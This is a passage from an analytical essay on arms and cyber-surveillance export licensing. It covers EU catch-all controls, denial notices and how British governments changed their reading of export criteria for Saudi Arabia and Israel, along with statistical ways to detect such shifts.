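| Lind's | 15% | 40% | 11% | Grant |
| Lind's, with Moreau's view of the record | 15% | 60% | 14% | Grant |
| Lind's, with Moreau's view of access | 50% | 40% | 24% | Refuse |
| Moreau's | 50% | 60% | 34% | Refuse |

The officials reach different conclusions because they disagree about whether the ministry can keep its own directorates separate. They also disagree about Ruritania's record, but that doesn't decide the case, since even if Lind were certain that state security would misuse the system, her overall figure would be only 19%. Before deciding, they would therefore learn more by asking how the data centre controls access than by collecting more reports on the detentions. With other numbers the record could have been decisive, but changing one estimate at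 a time would still show which disagreement mattered.

The Council gives member states one sentence of guidance on reaching a conclusion under Criterion Two, which is to make a judgement from the information they have gathered. It doesn't ask officials to do a calculation, assign scores or give any factor priority over another. It calls individual judgement "an essential part of the process", and member states remain "fully entitled" to their own interpretations. Lind and Moreau have both followed the Council's guidance.

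### Unlisted surveillance technology

The company also makes a smaller product, which telecommunications operators use to relieve congestion. It relies on deep packet inspection, which reads the contents of internet traffic as well as its addresses. An added search module lets police follow one subscriber. Suppose the ministry orders this product instead, and it falls outside every entry on the dual-use list.

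Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821 contains a catch-all control for unlisted cyber-surveillance items. An exporter needs a licence if the licensing authority tells it that the items "are or may be intended" for use in connection with internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The exporter must notify the authority only if it is "aware" that the items are intended for such a use, not merely that they may be. The authority then decides whether to require a licence.

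Under the regulation, a dual-use item is a cyber-surveillance item if it is "specially designed" for watching people covertly through the data in computer or telecommunications systems. It need only do one thing with that data, such as collect or analyse it. In the 2024 guidelines, which the European Commission also issued as a recommendation, the Council of the European Union interprets "specially designed" to mean that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the design, though the item may have other uses. Surveillance is covert if people cannot objectively expect it. Products for billing, marketing or network security fall outside the definition, as do ordinary video cameras in public places.

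These definitions don't settle the status of the smaller product. The product as a whole is mainly for managing traffic, so it would probably fall outside Article 5, but its search module is mainly for surveillance. Under the guidelines, a complete system can qualify even if its cameras do not, which gives some support for assessing whatever the buyer will actually operate. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, thinks the control could reach deep packet inspection components sold as civilian products if they were specially designed for covert surveillance. It also finds the guidelines unclear about facial recognition, because much of the footage comes from visible cameras.

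The guidelines explain "aware" as "positive knowledge of the intended misuse", so suspecting that misuse is possible is not enough. But an exporter must take steps to learn about the buyer and the likely use, rather than avoid knowledge by staying passive. "Intended" likewise requires assessing the actual case, and a theoretical risk doesn't count.

An interior ministry is unlikely to disclose that it plans to spy on journalists, so exporters have to infer its intentions. To help them, the Council lists red flags, including marketing that promotes an item for covert surveillance, reports that others have misused a similar item, and an end user with obvious ties to a government that has a record of repression. The company can find at least two of these in Ruritania. The guidelines don't say how many red flags amount to knowledge, and the company might honestly conclude that it has only a suspicion.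 It would then have no duty to notify anyone, although the guidelines encourage exporters to share what their checks reveal. The authority could still require a licence on the same facts, because the product "may be intended" for repression, but only if it found out about the sale.

If the authority requires a licence, it must take the considerations in the Common Position into account, so officials repeat much of the assessment that Lind and Moreau made. SIPRI objected in 2024 that the Council's guide for licensing officials was about military equipment and did not cover a buyer's past use of surveillance tools. The 2025 edition still has no questions under Criterion Two about who authorises interception or who reviews it afterwards. For Ruritania, those questions might be more useful than several of the general ones about treaties.

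SIPRI found that governments and exporters had made little use of Article 5 by October 2024, probably in part because exporters were unsure how to apply it. Companies had asked for worked examples, but the guidelines contain none. Five member states had by then imposed their own licensing requirements for cyber-surveillance items linked to repression, according to the National Law Review's *EU Member States Implement Additional Measures to Regulate Export* (2024).

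The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists 320 applications for listed and unlisted surveillance items combined in 2024, the latest year with published figures. Of these, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems.

| Cyber-surveillance items | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Licences refused | 20 | 13 |
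| Refusals as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

The drop of seven refusals could easily have arisen by chance, so it does not show that governments have become more lenient. For other dual-use items, member states reported 487 refusals and 18,549 individual licences in 2024. If all the refusals concerned individual licences, the refusal rate was about 2.6%. Officials may therefore be somewhat stricter with surveillance technology, or its buyers may present more risk.

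Outsiders can't investigate further, because member states report the types of technology and the destinations separately. Human Rights Watch complained in 2026 that this makes it impossible to tell which technology went to which country (Quartz, 2026). The Commission told the organisation that combined figures could reveal commercial secrets because so few companies export these items.

### Conditions and checks after shipment

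Moreau might accept the original sale if conditions could reduce the risk enough. If his other estimates stay the same, the chance that state security gains access would have to fall from 50% to below about 26% to bring the overall chance of misuse below 20%. The government could require the ministry to install the system in a separate building, or the company to deliver it only after the election. It could also require software that stops working unless the company receives a complete log of searches each month.

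Some conditions depend more than others on the ministry's cooperation. A later delivery date does not require it, and the monthly log shows when the ministry is not cooperating. Separate premises help only as long as the ministry keeps them separate. The Council's advice on diversion refers to a judgement made "after the establishment of mitigation measures", which suggests that officials should give little weight to premises the ministry has not yet built.

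Governments can also check on goods after shipment. The Council recommends that end-user certificates include a verification clause, in which the importing country agrees to work out with the exporting country how to monitor the goods. It describes these checks as complementary and keeps the emphasis on the assessment before the licence. Inspections always require the importing state's consent and cooperation, so Ruritania could refuse an inspection when it was most needed, even if it had agreed earlier.

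Checks also work less well for software than for vehicles. An inspector who visits the cybercrime directorate can confirm that the servers are in the right room. To find out whose messages the staff have read, the inspector would need the search records, which the ministry could refuse to release on the grounds that they concern criminal investigations. An annual inspection might therefore reduce the risk that someone moves the equipment but do little about the risk that worries Moreau.

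### Reassessment when facts change

Suppose Lind's government grants the licence for the original system. Six months later, a Ruritanian newspaper publishes access records showing that state security officers have been using it. With d now at 100%, Lind's own estimate of the chance of misuse rises from 11% to 43%, and she would refuse a new application.

A government that finds a buyer now presents a clear risk can refuse its next application but leave its existing licence in force, unless something else, such as an arms embargo or national law, requires the government to reopen that licence. In its guide, the Council says that member states are "encouraged to reassess" licences when relevant new information appears, and that they "may decide" to do so.

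Exporters have an interest in this arrangement because they need to know that a government won't cancel a contract because of a newspaper story. The case for reassessment is that the licence was based on a forecast that has turned out to be wrong. A middle course would be to suspend deliveries while officials check whether the records are authentic.

Reassessment also comes too late for anything the ministry already has. The government can stop further shipments, spare parts and licensed software updates, but it can't retrieve the servers. Stopping the updates could still matter in Ruritania, since state security's previous system failed without its supplier's support. A condition requiring delivery in stages would have given Lind's government more to withhold.

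### Denial notices

Suppose Moreau's government decides first and refuses the licence. Under the arms export procedure, it must enter a denial notice in an online system that the member states share. The Council requires the notice to identify the destination, the end user, the stated use, and the criteria and concrete facts behind the refusal. Revoking a licence also counts as a denial, and rejecting a formal written enquiry before any contract exists can count as one if the enquiry was precise enough for officials to judge.

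A competitor in Lind's country then applies to sell the ministry a comparable system. If Lind's government considers the sale "essentially identical" to the one Moreau's government refused, it must consult that government before granting a licence. Moreau's government has three weeks to reply or say it needs longer. If it does neither, Lind's government may assume there is no objection. Lind's government makes the final decision and must inform the other member states within a month of doing so.

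Officials call it an undercut when one state grants a licence that another has refused. The procedure allows undercuts but makes them uncomfortable. Lind would have to read Moreau's reasons, including his concerns about the shared data centre, and her government would have to defend its decision to colleagues in other capitals. If Ruritania later misused the system, they would all know that her government had ignored his warning. Consultation can also improve the decision, since Moreau may have information that Lind lacks.

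The discouragement is weaker in some cases. Governments must also judge whether two sales are essentially identical, based on the technical specifications, quantities, customers and end users. Lind's government might argue that a system without the contact-mapping function is a different product. If a government refuses solely because its national policy is stricter than the Common Position, it must still issue a notice, but other states don't have to consult it. If an exporter withdraws its application because officials have hinted that they will refuse it, there may be no refusal to report.

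Regulation 2021/821 provides for similar consultations on refusals to license dual-use items. According to the European Commission, British officials who license exports from Northern Ireland can also use a separate electronic tool to see those refusals and consult the governments that issued them.

The order of decisions matters too, because member states must report refusals to one another but disclose individual approvals only voluntarily. If Lind's government had decided first, Moreau's might never have heard of the sale. A government that starts to read the criteria more narrowly therefore must consult another state only if that state has already refused an essentially identical export.

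## How British governments changed their reading of the criteria

British governments have repeatedly changed how they read their tests for arms and dual-use exports. Ministers announced some of these changes to Parliament, but others became public only through press reports, a court case or an inquiry.

### Iran, Iraq and the Scott Report

During the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, government guidelines committed Britain not to sell weapons to either side, but Britain armed both. The government also advised a company called Matrix Churchill on how to sell to Iraq despite an embargo, so the company knew more about the policy in force than anyone who relied on the guidelines. The resulting scandal led to an inquiry and the Scott Report of 1996. *Missing in Action* (Stavrianakis, 2022), a critical history of British arms exports, argues that the episode shaped the controls Britain has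 today.

The Labour government elected in 1997 began publishing an annual report on arms exports, and a joint committee of MPs began to examine it. In 2000 ministers combined Britain's own criteria with the EU's in a single text, the Consolidated Criteria. Outsiders could now compare the criteria with the published licensing figures, although the figures did not identify the end users.

Even so, a government could change its reading of the criteria without announcing it. After the 1999 military coup in Pakistan, The Guardian published a leaked account of a government meeting, which described "in effect a moratorium" on licence applications for Pakistan. Officials were neither granting nor refusing licences, a practice Stavrianakis calls regulation by delay. Other EU governments therefore received no denial notices, and could let their own exporters take over British exporters' business without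 knowing that Britain had concerns.

When India and Pakistan came close to war in 2002, ministers and MPs disagreed openly about the criterion on regional peace. The MPs' committee saw it as a way to prevent conflict and expected licensing to tighten as tension rose. The government said it had refused every export it judged to carry a clear risk of aggressive use, and that both countries had legitimate defence needs. Jack Straw, then foreign secretary, told the committee that an export the criteria did not rule out "ought to be made". On that view, an official who is unsure whether a criterion applies has a reason to approve the export.

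### Assurances and components in 2002

British policy towards Israel changed in two ways in 2002, one of which concerned Israel's assurances about British equipment. In November 2000 Israel had assured Britain that it would not use the equipment in the occupied territories. In February 2002 ministers relied on such assurances when they said they had no evidence that it had done so. On a tour of the West Bank, a British defence attaché then saw modified British-supplied troop carriers. The government announced that it would no longer take the assurances into account, and a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that nothing usable for internal repression or external aggression would get a licence. The value of individual licences for Israel fell from £22.5 million in 2001 to between £9 million and £10 million in each of the next two years. The fall is consistent with a stricter reading of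 the criteria, but the figures can't confirm one without details of the end users and the grounds for refusal. Stavrianakis suspects that ministers stopped asking for assurances mainly to avoid the embarrassment of seeing them broken.

The other change concerned incorporation, in which a foreign manufacturer builds imported components into its own product. British companies made head-up displays, which project flight data in front of a pilot, for American F-16 fighters that the United States then sold to Israel. The government announced five factors that officials would consider alongside the criteria in such cases, including the importance of Britain's defence and security relationship with the incorporating country. Ministers said interrupting the supply would have "serious implications" for defence relations with the United States. They then allowed the displays to go to the American manufacturer.

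The government had thus become stricter about equipment shipped directly to Israel while making it easier to approve parts that reached Israel through America. The risk that the Israeli air force would misuse an F-16 was the same whichever route its display had taken, but the consequences for Britain of refusing a licence differed. Britain later admitted that Israel had "almost certainly" used F-16s with British displays in its 2008–09 operation in Gaza.

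### Yemen and the "isolated incidents" decision

In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen. Britain issued £2.9 billion of individual licences for Saudi Arabia that year, mostly to complete an earlier sale of Typhoon fighters. Ministers at first told Parliament confidently that the coalition was respecting humanitarian law, but in July 2016 they took the unusual step of correcting the parliamentary record to express uncertainty about Saudi conduct. Officials logged allegations of unlawful strikes but did not decide whether any strike had broken the law. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that approach irrational, and the government stopped granting new licences for the coalition while it worked out a new method.

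The government announced the result in July 2020. Officials would now treat credible allegations as if they were violations, which is stricter than waiting for proof. But they found that these possible violations were "isolated incidents" without a clear pattern. Ministers concluded there was no clear risk of serious violations in future, and licensing resumed. Stavrianakis reports that officials had cleared about 500 applications from the backlog by November.

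Most of the argument rests on the step from "no pattern" to "no clear risk". The criterion is about whether an item might be used in *a* serious violation, and one more isolated incident would be enough. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes and each has a 0.1% chance of being a serious violation, independently of the others. There is no pattern at all, yet the chance of at least one violation is

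1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

One defence of the government's approach is that almost any air force at war, including those of Britain's closest allies, would fail a stricter test. Looking for a pattern of violations separates forces that break the law by policy or neglect from those that make occasional errors. But it also replaces the criterion's question with a narrower one about the buyer's general attitude.

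Whether officials see a pattern also depends on what they compare. Coalition aircraft hit hospitals, a ceramics factory and a funeral. These strikes may seem unrelated when sorted by type of target, but officials who examine how the coalition chose and checked its targets may find the same failure each time.

### The 2014 and 2021 texts compared

The criteria that Trevelyan announced in December 2021 replaced a version from March 2014. The main changes to the grounds for refusal are below.

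| Ground | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion Two: finding the risk | "if there is a clear risk" | "if it determines there is a clear risk" |
| Criterion Two: link to repression | items "might be used for" it | items "might be used to commit or facilitate" it |
| Criterion Two: link to a serious violation of humanitarian law | items might be used "in the commission of" one | items "might be used to commit or facilitate" one |
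| Criterion Three: peace within the country | items that "would provoke or prolong armed conflicts or aggravate existing tensions" | clear risk that the items "would, overall, undermine" internal peace and security |
| Criterion Four: peace more widely | clear risk that the recipient "would use the items aggressively against another country" or to assert a territorial claim by force | clear risk that the items "would, overall, undermine" peace and security |

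The 2014 text already had "clear risk" in both parts of Criterion Two. *UK's revised arms export criteria*, an analysis by AOAV, a charity that studies armed violence, mistakenly describes "clear risk" as a new and weaker test that replaced "a risk".

The 2021 text added the words "if it determines". Stavrianakis argues that they give ministers "free rein" to ignore inconvenient evidence and leave less room for legal challenges. A critic now has to attack the government's finding, or its failure to make one, and can no longer simply argue that a clear risk existed. The practical difference may be smaller, because ministers had already assumed the discretion that the new words made explicit. In 2002, under the Consolidated Criteria, they described their duty as refusing exports where "we judged" the risk to be clear.

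The word "facilitate", by contrast, widens the criterion. If an army uses British-made helicopters to carry ammunition and food to troops who are shelling civilians, a lawyer could argue that the helicopters are not used "in the commission of" the shelling, but would find it much harder to argue that they do not facilitate it. In 2009 a Foreign Office minister told MPs that the Sri Lankan army had used its helicopters mainly for medical evacuation, supplies and passengers, and much less for taking troops to forward areas. The distinction between these uses matters less under the 2021 wording, because supplying an army can facilitate what it does.

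The changes to Criteria Three and Four are harder to classify as stricter or looser. The old Criterion Three prohibited only items that "would" provoke or prolong a conflict, with no mention of risk, so officials could require near-certainty. A clear risk is now enough for refusal, but the harm must outweigh any benefit to peace. Provoking or prolonging a conflict, once a ground for refusal in itself, is now one factor among several. Criterion Four now covers many more harms than aggression, but officials must again weigh harms against benefits. The 2021 text makes it easier for an official to approve a sale if they believe that arming a government will end its civil war sooner, but it gives officials without that belief more grounds for refusal.

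Control Arms UK, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, welcomed the amendments that brought the criteria closer to the Arms Trade Treaty. According to AOAV, the coalition objected that ministers had consulted nobody outside government, and it suspected that the litigation over Saudi Arabia had prompted some of the changes. The timing fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it, because leaving the EU also gave ministers a reason to revise a text that referred to EU rules.

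### Israel and the suspension of September 2024

The Conservative government did not suspend licences after Israel's war in Gaza began in October 2023. When it left office in July 2024, 67 military licences associated with the Israeli government were active. Great Reporter's *Secret UK Arms Files Reveal Wartime Exports and Unanswered Questions* reports, based on files that Channel 4 News obtained, that companies had used 25 of these licences since the war began, including some for targeting equipment.

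On 2 September 2024 the new Labour government suspended about 30 of some 350 licences. The suspension covered parts for F-16 fighters and drones, naval systems and targeting equipment. UK Parliament's *Statement from the Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2024) describes a clear risk that Israel might use some British exports in serious violations of humanitarian law. The foreign secretary had found that Israel could comply with that law and that its leaders said they were committed to doing so, but he had "significant doubts" about its record.

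The government reached this finding differently from the one on Saudi Arabia. In September 2025 an MP put it to Hamish Falconer, then Middle East minister, that the Foreign Office had lacked the information to decide 411 of 413 alleged violations. In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Falconer accepted the general point. He said that outsiders can rarely judge whether a strike was lawful, because that depends on the attacker's intentions and intelligence. Restrictions on aid and the treatment of detainees are easier to judge, and the government could reach an overall conclusion from these without deciding each incident. In 2020 officials had looked for a pattern among the incidents, but now the government could find a clear risk without reaching conclusions about them.

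This is a wider reading of the same criterion, but the legal situations also differed. Britain regards Israel as the occupying power in Gaza, with legal duties towards the population that Saudi Arabia did not have across Yemen. The change of government in July 2024 also makes it hard to tell how much of the shift came from new evidence and how much from new ministers.

### Which items the suspension reached

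After ministers found a clear risk, they had to decide which items it affected, and they chose to stop exports of those that could be used in military operations in Gaza. Parts for submarines and missile defence therefore remained eligible, as did components that Israeli companies would build into products for other countries.

Trainer aircraft are the hardest case. Chris Bryant, the trade minister, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that Israel could not use the aircraft in combat. When the chair pointed out that pilots trained on them might later fight over Gaza, Bryant said training took too long for those pilots to take part in the current fighting. The war had by then lasted 23 months. *UK arms export licensing system* (2026), by the pressure group Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), describes the trainer as the last aircraft that Israeli pilots fly before moving to F-35s and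 F-16s. If so, some pilots training on it when the war began could have reached combat squadrons before it ended. Bryant counted only the present operation and gave little weight to the word "facilitate".

The files that Channel 4 News obtained also cast doubt on how ministers classified licences. Ministers classed 33 as being for trainer aircraft, but Great Reporter found that only 16 had descriptions referring exclusively to such aircraft. The government replied that the files gave only a partial view of its assessments.

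The licence counts that ministers and newspapers quote are a poor guide to how strict the policy is. Individual licences usually expire after two years, so by July 2025 only three of the suspended licences remained. Westminster Brief's *Arms Export Licences* (2026) records that Bryant told MPs in January 2026 that officials were refusing new applications "on the same basis". By September 2026 Stephen Doughty, who had become Middle East minister, said Britain had suspended or refused more than 80 licences. The Jewish Chronicle's *Britain widens Israel arms ban to 80 export licences* treated this as an expansion of the ban. The Times of Israel's *UK official rejects claim London has broadened restrictions on Israel arms exports* reports that a British official denied it, saying the 50 or so additional cases were new applications that failed the 2024 test. If the official is right, the number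 of suspended licences fell by nine-tenths and the number of refusals rose steadily while the government's reading of the criteria stayed the same.

Licences for other goods continued, as the figures that ministers and MPs gave to the sub-committee show.

| Current licences for exports to Israel | July 2025 | Published April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-military goods | 180 | 192 |
| Military goods for re-export from Israel | 84 | 89 |
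| Military goods for company research, testing or manufacturing | 21 | 37 |
| Military goods for academic or civilian use | 7 | 9 |
| Military goods that the Israeli government will or may finally hold | 55 | 68 |
| Total | 347 | 395 |

Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) found that Britain issued £127.6 million of individual military licences for Israel between October and December 2024, more than in 2020 to 2023 combined. Ministers replied that licence values are upper limits, not the value of goods delivered, and that about half of the total was for goods that would be re-exported from Israel. The increase shows how much trade a test limited to Gaza still allowed, but given these caveats it doesn't show that officials ignored the suspension.

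The assumption about re-exports became harder to maintain in 2026. British companies had sent drone parts to Israel for aircraft bound for Romania, but the aircraft had not left Israel. Bryant had told MPs in 2025 that it would be a breach of the licence if goods did not end up where the exporter had declared. In July 2026 he said that the "only point at issue" was whether the Israeli state would use them. When the chair reminded him of his earlier answer, he agreed that it was still true but said the parts were merely delayed. The Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that in the same session he put the risk of diversion to the Israeli military at "very low". Under his 2026 reading, unlike his 2025 one, the goods could stay in Israel without breaching the licence as long as the Israeli state did not use them.

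### The F-35 exception

The September 2024 statement made one exception, for parts for the F-35 fighter. British companies could no longer send these parts directly to Israel, but they could still supply the pool of spares shared by all the countries that operate the aircraft, including Israel. Ministers said they could not exclude Israel from the pool without disrupting the whole programme, on which NATO air forces depend.

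They relied on a sentence in Trevelyan's 2021 announcement rather than claiming that these parts passed the criteria. Under that sentence, the criteria apply "without prejudice" to "specific measures" that ministers may announce to Parliament. Bryant later confirmed to MPs that the government had used this power to set the criteria aside. He said it had also used the power after Russia invaded Ukraine, to halt exports while it prepared sanctions. Ministers can therefore use it to make the regime stricter or looser in a particular case.

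The exception resembles the 2002 decision on F-16 displays. In both cases British parts reached Israel through an American-led supply chain, and ministers gave weight to Britain's alliances. In 2002, however, officials weighed the alliance as one factor alongside the criteria in each application. In 2024 ministers exempted an entire programme from the criteria, so officials no longer had to judge whether there was a clear risk of misuse. The 2024 approach is more open, because Parliament knows which test ministers set aside and why. It also goes further, since no evidence about an Israeli F-35 would oblige officials to refuse a part for the pool.

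Britain still had to satisfy the Arms Trade Treaty, which ministers cannot set aside with a statement. Falconer argued that the treaty's "overriding risk" test is a balancing test, and that damage to NATO's air forces would undermine peace and security more than supplying the pool would. Liam Byrne, the sub-committee's chair, said he could find no academic support for this reading, although the commentary by Casey-Maslen and colleagues offers some. If the test is a threshold, as several states have declared, the benefits to NATO would not justify an export that carried a serious enough risk.

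Evidence about how Israel uses the aircraft is limited. In 2025 Falconer knew of one F-35 strike in Gaza, in July 2024, and supposed that Israel usually kept the aircraft for missions that needed stealth. A year later a Ministry of Defence official told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the ministry had "no evidence", apart from occasional press reports, that Israel was using F-35s in Gaza. He also said that the ministry did not monitor Israeli aircraft, which makes the lack of evidence much less reassuring.

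Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, has proposed a narrower exception. Britain would keep supplying the pool but mark its parts as not for use in aircraft sent to Israel, as she says the Netherlands does. Bryant answered proposals of this kind by saying that changing the programme required the agreement of seven countries. A label might also be unenforceable once parts are mixed in a common store. Labelling would at least make Israeli use a licensing matter again, and a breach would affect future applications.

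### The occupation test of September 2026

In 2024 ministers noted that Israel's leaders affirmed their commitment to humanitarian law. By July 2026 the government's view had hardened, and Doughty told MPs that British assessments "continue to find that Israel is not committed" to upholding that law in Gaza. The licensing test still covered only items for use there.

In *Foreign Secretary Oral Statement on Israel-Palestine*, delivered on 8 September, Ed Miliband (2026) announced what he called a new approach to the conflict. Britain would keep the existing suspension of licences and also refuse applications for "arms and other exports that materially contribute to the occupation", according to a transcript carried by Radio4all. Miliband called this "in effect a double lock" and said the ban would last as long as the occupation did. The 2024 statement, by contrast, had allowed for reinstating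 the licences if Israel's conduct improved.

The new occupation test differs from Criterion Two in what officials assess as well as in its duration. Under Criterion Two, officials consider whether someone might use the item in a serious violation. An export can fail the occupation test because it helps maintain an unlawful situation, even if nobody uses it in an identifiable atrocity. A listed sensor for a West Bank checkpoint might have passed a test confined to Gaza but could fail this one.

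In a written answer to MPs on 13 October, Doughty confirmed that the test covers incorporation licences (UK Parliament, *Israel*, 2026). Two days later, in another written answer, he reported that officials had reviewed every current licence for Israel and suspended none (UK Parliament, *Israel*, 2026). He explained that the fighting in Gaza had already led the government to suspend licences for items that might contribute to the occupation.

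That is plausible for aircraft parts and targeting equipment, which an army can use in either territory, but less obvious for the rest. In September the trade department said that trainer aircraft parts did not materially contribute to the occupation, though the Foreign Office had previously acknowledged that the aircraft helped to develop "an offensive capacity", according to Common Dreams' *UK's New Israel Sanctions Haven't Actually Suspended Any Weapons Transfers*. CAAT wants the test to cover incorporation licences even when the finished product leaves Israel, because the sales bring income to Israeli arms companies. Doughty's answers don't settle whether income counts as a material contribution. If it did, the government would have to reconsider most of the 89 re-export licences.

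The wording of the test is also inconsistent. Officials reviewed current licences to see whether the items "might" contribute materially. For new licences, Doughty used "might" for items that Israel could use in Gaza but "would" for items that contribute to the occupation, and "would" is harder to show. Ministers may not have intended the difference, but an official who wanted to approve a doubtful export could rely on it. Because the answers don't link the test to any of the eight criteria, officials have no established guidance on how to apply it.

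### Whether each round of violence starts afresh

Stavrianakis argues more broadly that British officials assess risk "as if neither the past nor the future exist". In this account, they consider each round of violence in isolation from earlier ones and treat each ceasefire as the end of the risk, so buyers can restock for the next round.

Sri Lanka is her clearest example. After a ceasefire in the civil war began in 2002, officials concluded that there was no longer a clear risk, and Britain licensed small arms and parts for naval vessels and helicopters. The ceasefire broke down, and Mike Gapes, an MP on the committee that examined arms exports, later said that much of the army's stockpile "undoubtedly came from the United Kingdom". Officials refused a handful of licences in 2007 and 2008 but approved helicopter parts and communications equipment late in 2008. They revoked those licences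 in 2009, after the final offensive.

Gaza is a more revealing case because ministers briefly tried a different approach. During the 2014 war they identified 12 licences for parts that Israel might be using. A ceasefire followed in August, and they left the licences in force but promised to suspend them if "significant hostilities" resumed, saying they would then be unable to tell whether exports met the criteria. Under this promise, missing evidence would have counted against the exporter, which it normally did not. The minister responsible could not say what made hostilities significant. In July 2015 the government dropped the promise, saying the facts were now clearer, and returned to its normal procedure.

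Successive governments have defended that procedure with consistent arguments. Bill Rammell, a Foreign Office minister, told MPs during the Sri Lankan controversy that if Britain went back through history "we would not sell arms to anybody". In 2025 Falconer said that each assessment must look at "the facts as they are on that day" and does not adopt the previous conclusion merely because it came first. Ministers also say that countries with violent pasts still have legitimate defence needs, and that a case-by-case system, unlike a general ban, can treat a submarine part differently from a bomb rack.

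Falconer's principle is sound, but it applies to conclusions rather than evidence. An official can reach a fresh conclusion while taking account of everything the buyer did in the previous 20 years. In 2009, after that winter's Gaza operation, David Miliband, then foreign secretary, told Parliament that judgements under the criteria were "in part based on past practice" and that evidence from the operation would inform all future decisions. Officials revoked several licences for naval radar parts that July. After the next operation, in 2012, a Foreign Office minister said that the government had not assessed whether Israel had used British weapons in it, and gave no sign that the 2009 findings still mattered.

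The future matters as much as the past. Stavrianakis lists six major Israeli operations in the 20 years from 2002 to 2021. If each year carried a 30% chance of another, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one during a two-year licence would be

1 − 0.7² = 51%.

A ceasefire on the day of the decision barely changes that figure unless there is reason to think it will hold. The figure is the chance of renewed fighting, not of unlawful use, so it doesn't show that Britain should have refused every licence. It does suggest that officials had more reason to keep the conditional suspension of August 2014 than to abandon it a year later.

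Since 2024 the government has behaved differently. After a ceasefire in Gaza took effect in late 2025, officials kept refusing licences on the basis of the earlier findings, which may show that they now give more weight to a buyer's record. But the killing continued, with more than 1,200 Palestinian deaths between the ceasefire and September 2026 by Miliband's count, so officials might have refused the same applications based on current events alone.

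## Telling whether a reading has narrowed, with evidence from other governments

British governments have both narrowed and widened their criteria, so their record can't show whether governments in general tend to narrow them. That requires evidence from other exporting countries, and a way to tell whether a government has changed how it reads its criteria or is applying the same reading to different facts or applications.

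### Why refusal rates are not enough

Suppose a licensing authority decides 1,000 applications a year. Its refusals fall from 50 one year to 20 the next, and a newspaper concludes that officials have loosened the test. To keep the example simple, assume that officials refuse only exports to risky destinations. Then

refusals = risky applications × share of them that officials refuse.

Either part of the product could have changed, or both.

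| Year and explanation | Risky applications | Share refused | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Second year, if officials loosened the test | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Second year, if exporters left risky markets | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Second year, if officials tightened the test and deterred exporters | 25 | 80% | 20 |

The newspaper might be right. But exporters might have moved from risky markets to safe ones for commercial reasons, while officials went on deciding as before. Officials might even have become much stricter, so that exporters stopped preparing applications that would probably fail. The fall in refusals is therefore compatible with a narrower reading, an unchanged one or a wider one.

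Publishing the number of applications for each destination would distinguish between these explanations in the example. It would help less in practice, because exporters might stop applying to send a country riot guns while still applying to send it radios. The refusal rate for that country would then fall even if officials treated each kind of item as before.

### Better evidence of a shift

The most direct test for a changed reading is to decide old applications again. An auditor could take 40 old files, remove the original decisions and anything that officials learned later, and give them to the current staff. Suppose the original officials refused 20 of the 40 and the current staff refuse eight. Careful officials disagree, as Lind and Moreau did over Ruritania, so some decisions will change by chance, but chance should change them in both directions. If 13 refusals become approvals and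 only one approval becomes a refusal, the probability of a split at least that lopsided towards approval is

(14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.1%.

The auditor could then be fairly confident that the reading had narrowed, or at least that the current staff were more lenient.

Only a government can run this test, because the files are confidential. Outsiders can look for similar comparisons that arise by chance, such as a police force ordering the same equipment before and after a change of minister. Figures on refusals by criterion also help, although they can change because officials record refusals differently. Published reasons are more direct evidence of how officials understand a risk standard, but ministers may choose them with an audience in mind.

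Approval rates before and after a coup or massacre offer another comparison. Suppose officials approve 90% of applications for a country before a coup and 60% afterwards, while approvals for a similar country without a coup fall from 90% to 85%. The coup then accounts for about 25 percentage points of the fall. If a comparable coup ten years later reduces approvals by only 10 points, officials may be reading the criterion more narrowly. The comparison has to include applications that exporters withdrew or officials left undecided, because an informal freeze, like Britain's on Pakistan after 1999, would otherwise barely appear in it.

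### Statistical research on arms and human rights

*The organized hypocrisy of ethical foreign policy* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) is the most detailed study here. It covers deliveries of major conventional arms from France, Germany, Britain and the United States to developing countries between 1992 and 2004. All four governments had by then promised to consider human rights when they licensed arms.

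The study treats exporting as two decisions, whether a country receives any arms and how large a share of the exporter's total it receives. In simplified form, the two equations are

log-odds of receiving any arms = a₁ + b₁H + c₁D + other factors

log of the share received = a₂ + b₂H + c₂D + other factors.

H is a five-point score for political imprisonment, torture and killings, with higher numbers for worse abuses. D runs from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. The other factors include military alliances, trade, distance, income, armed conflict and the buyer's military capacity. Perkins and Neumayer measured all of them two years before the deliveries, because arms arrive some time after a government licenses them. If exporters discriminated against abusive governments, b₁ or b₂ should be negative.

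Neither was negative and statistically significant for any of the four exporters. Human rights and democracy also made no significant difference to whether a country received arms at all. The differences appeared in the share of arms each country received.

| Exporter | Worse human rights abuses | More democratic government |
|---|---|---|
| France | No significant effect on share | Smaller share |
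| Germany | No significant effect on share | Larger share |
| Britain | No significant effect on share | Smaller share |
| United States | Larger share | No significant effect on share |

When Perkins and Neumayer compared only the worst abusers and the most autocratic governments with everyone else, the American result became stronger and Germany's preference for democracies disappeared. The worst abusers were more likely to receive any American arms. In the main results, allies of Germany, Britain and the United States were more likely to qualify for arms, and so were larger trading partners of France, Britain and the United States.

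The political scientist Shannon Blanton had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion about the United States. She found that after the Cold War, countries with poor human rights records were less likely to qualify for American arms, though their records did not affect how much they received if they qualified. Perkins and Neumayer suggest that the data may explain the disagreement. Blanton counted the value of sales agreements, including those for small arms, whereas they counted deliveries of large weapons. Her models also left out military capacity, alliances, trade and distance. Both results could be correct if the United States was stricter about small arms than about large weapons.

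These studies measure how much human rights mattered over a whole period. A government that always ignored abuses would produce much the same result as one that began strictly and became lax. To detect narrowing, a researcher could add a term for the change over time:

effect of abuses = b + gT,

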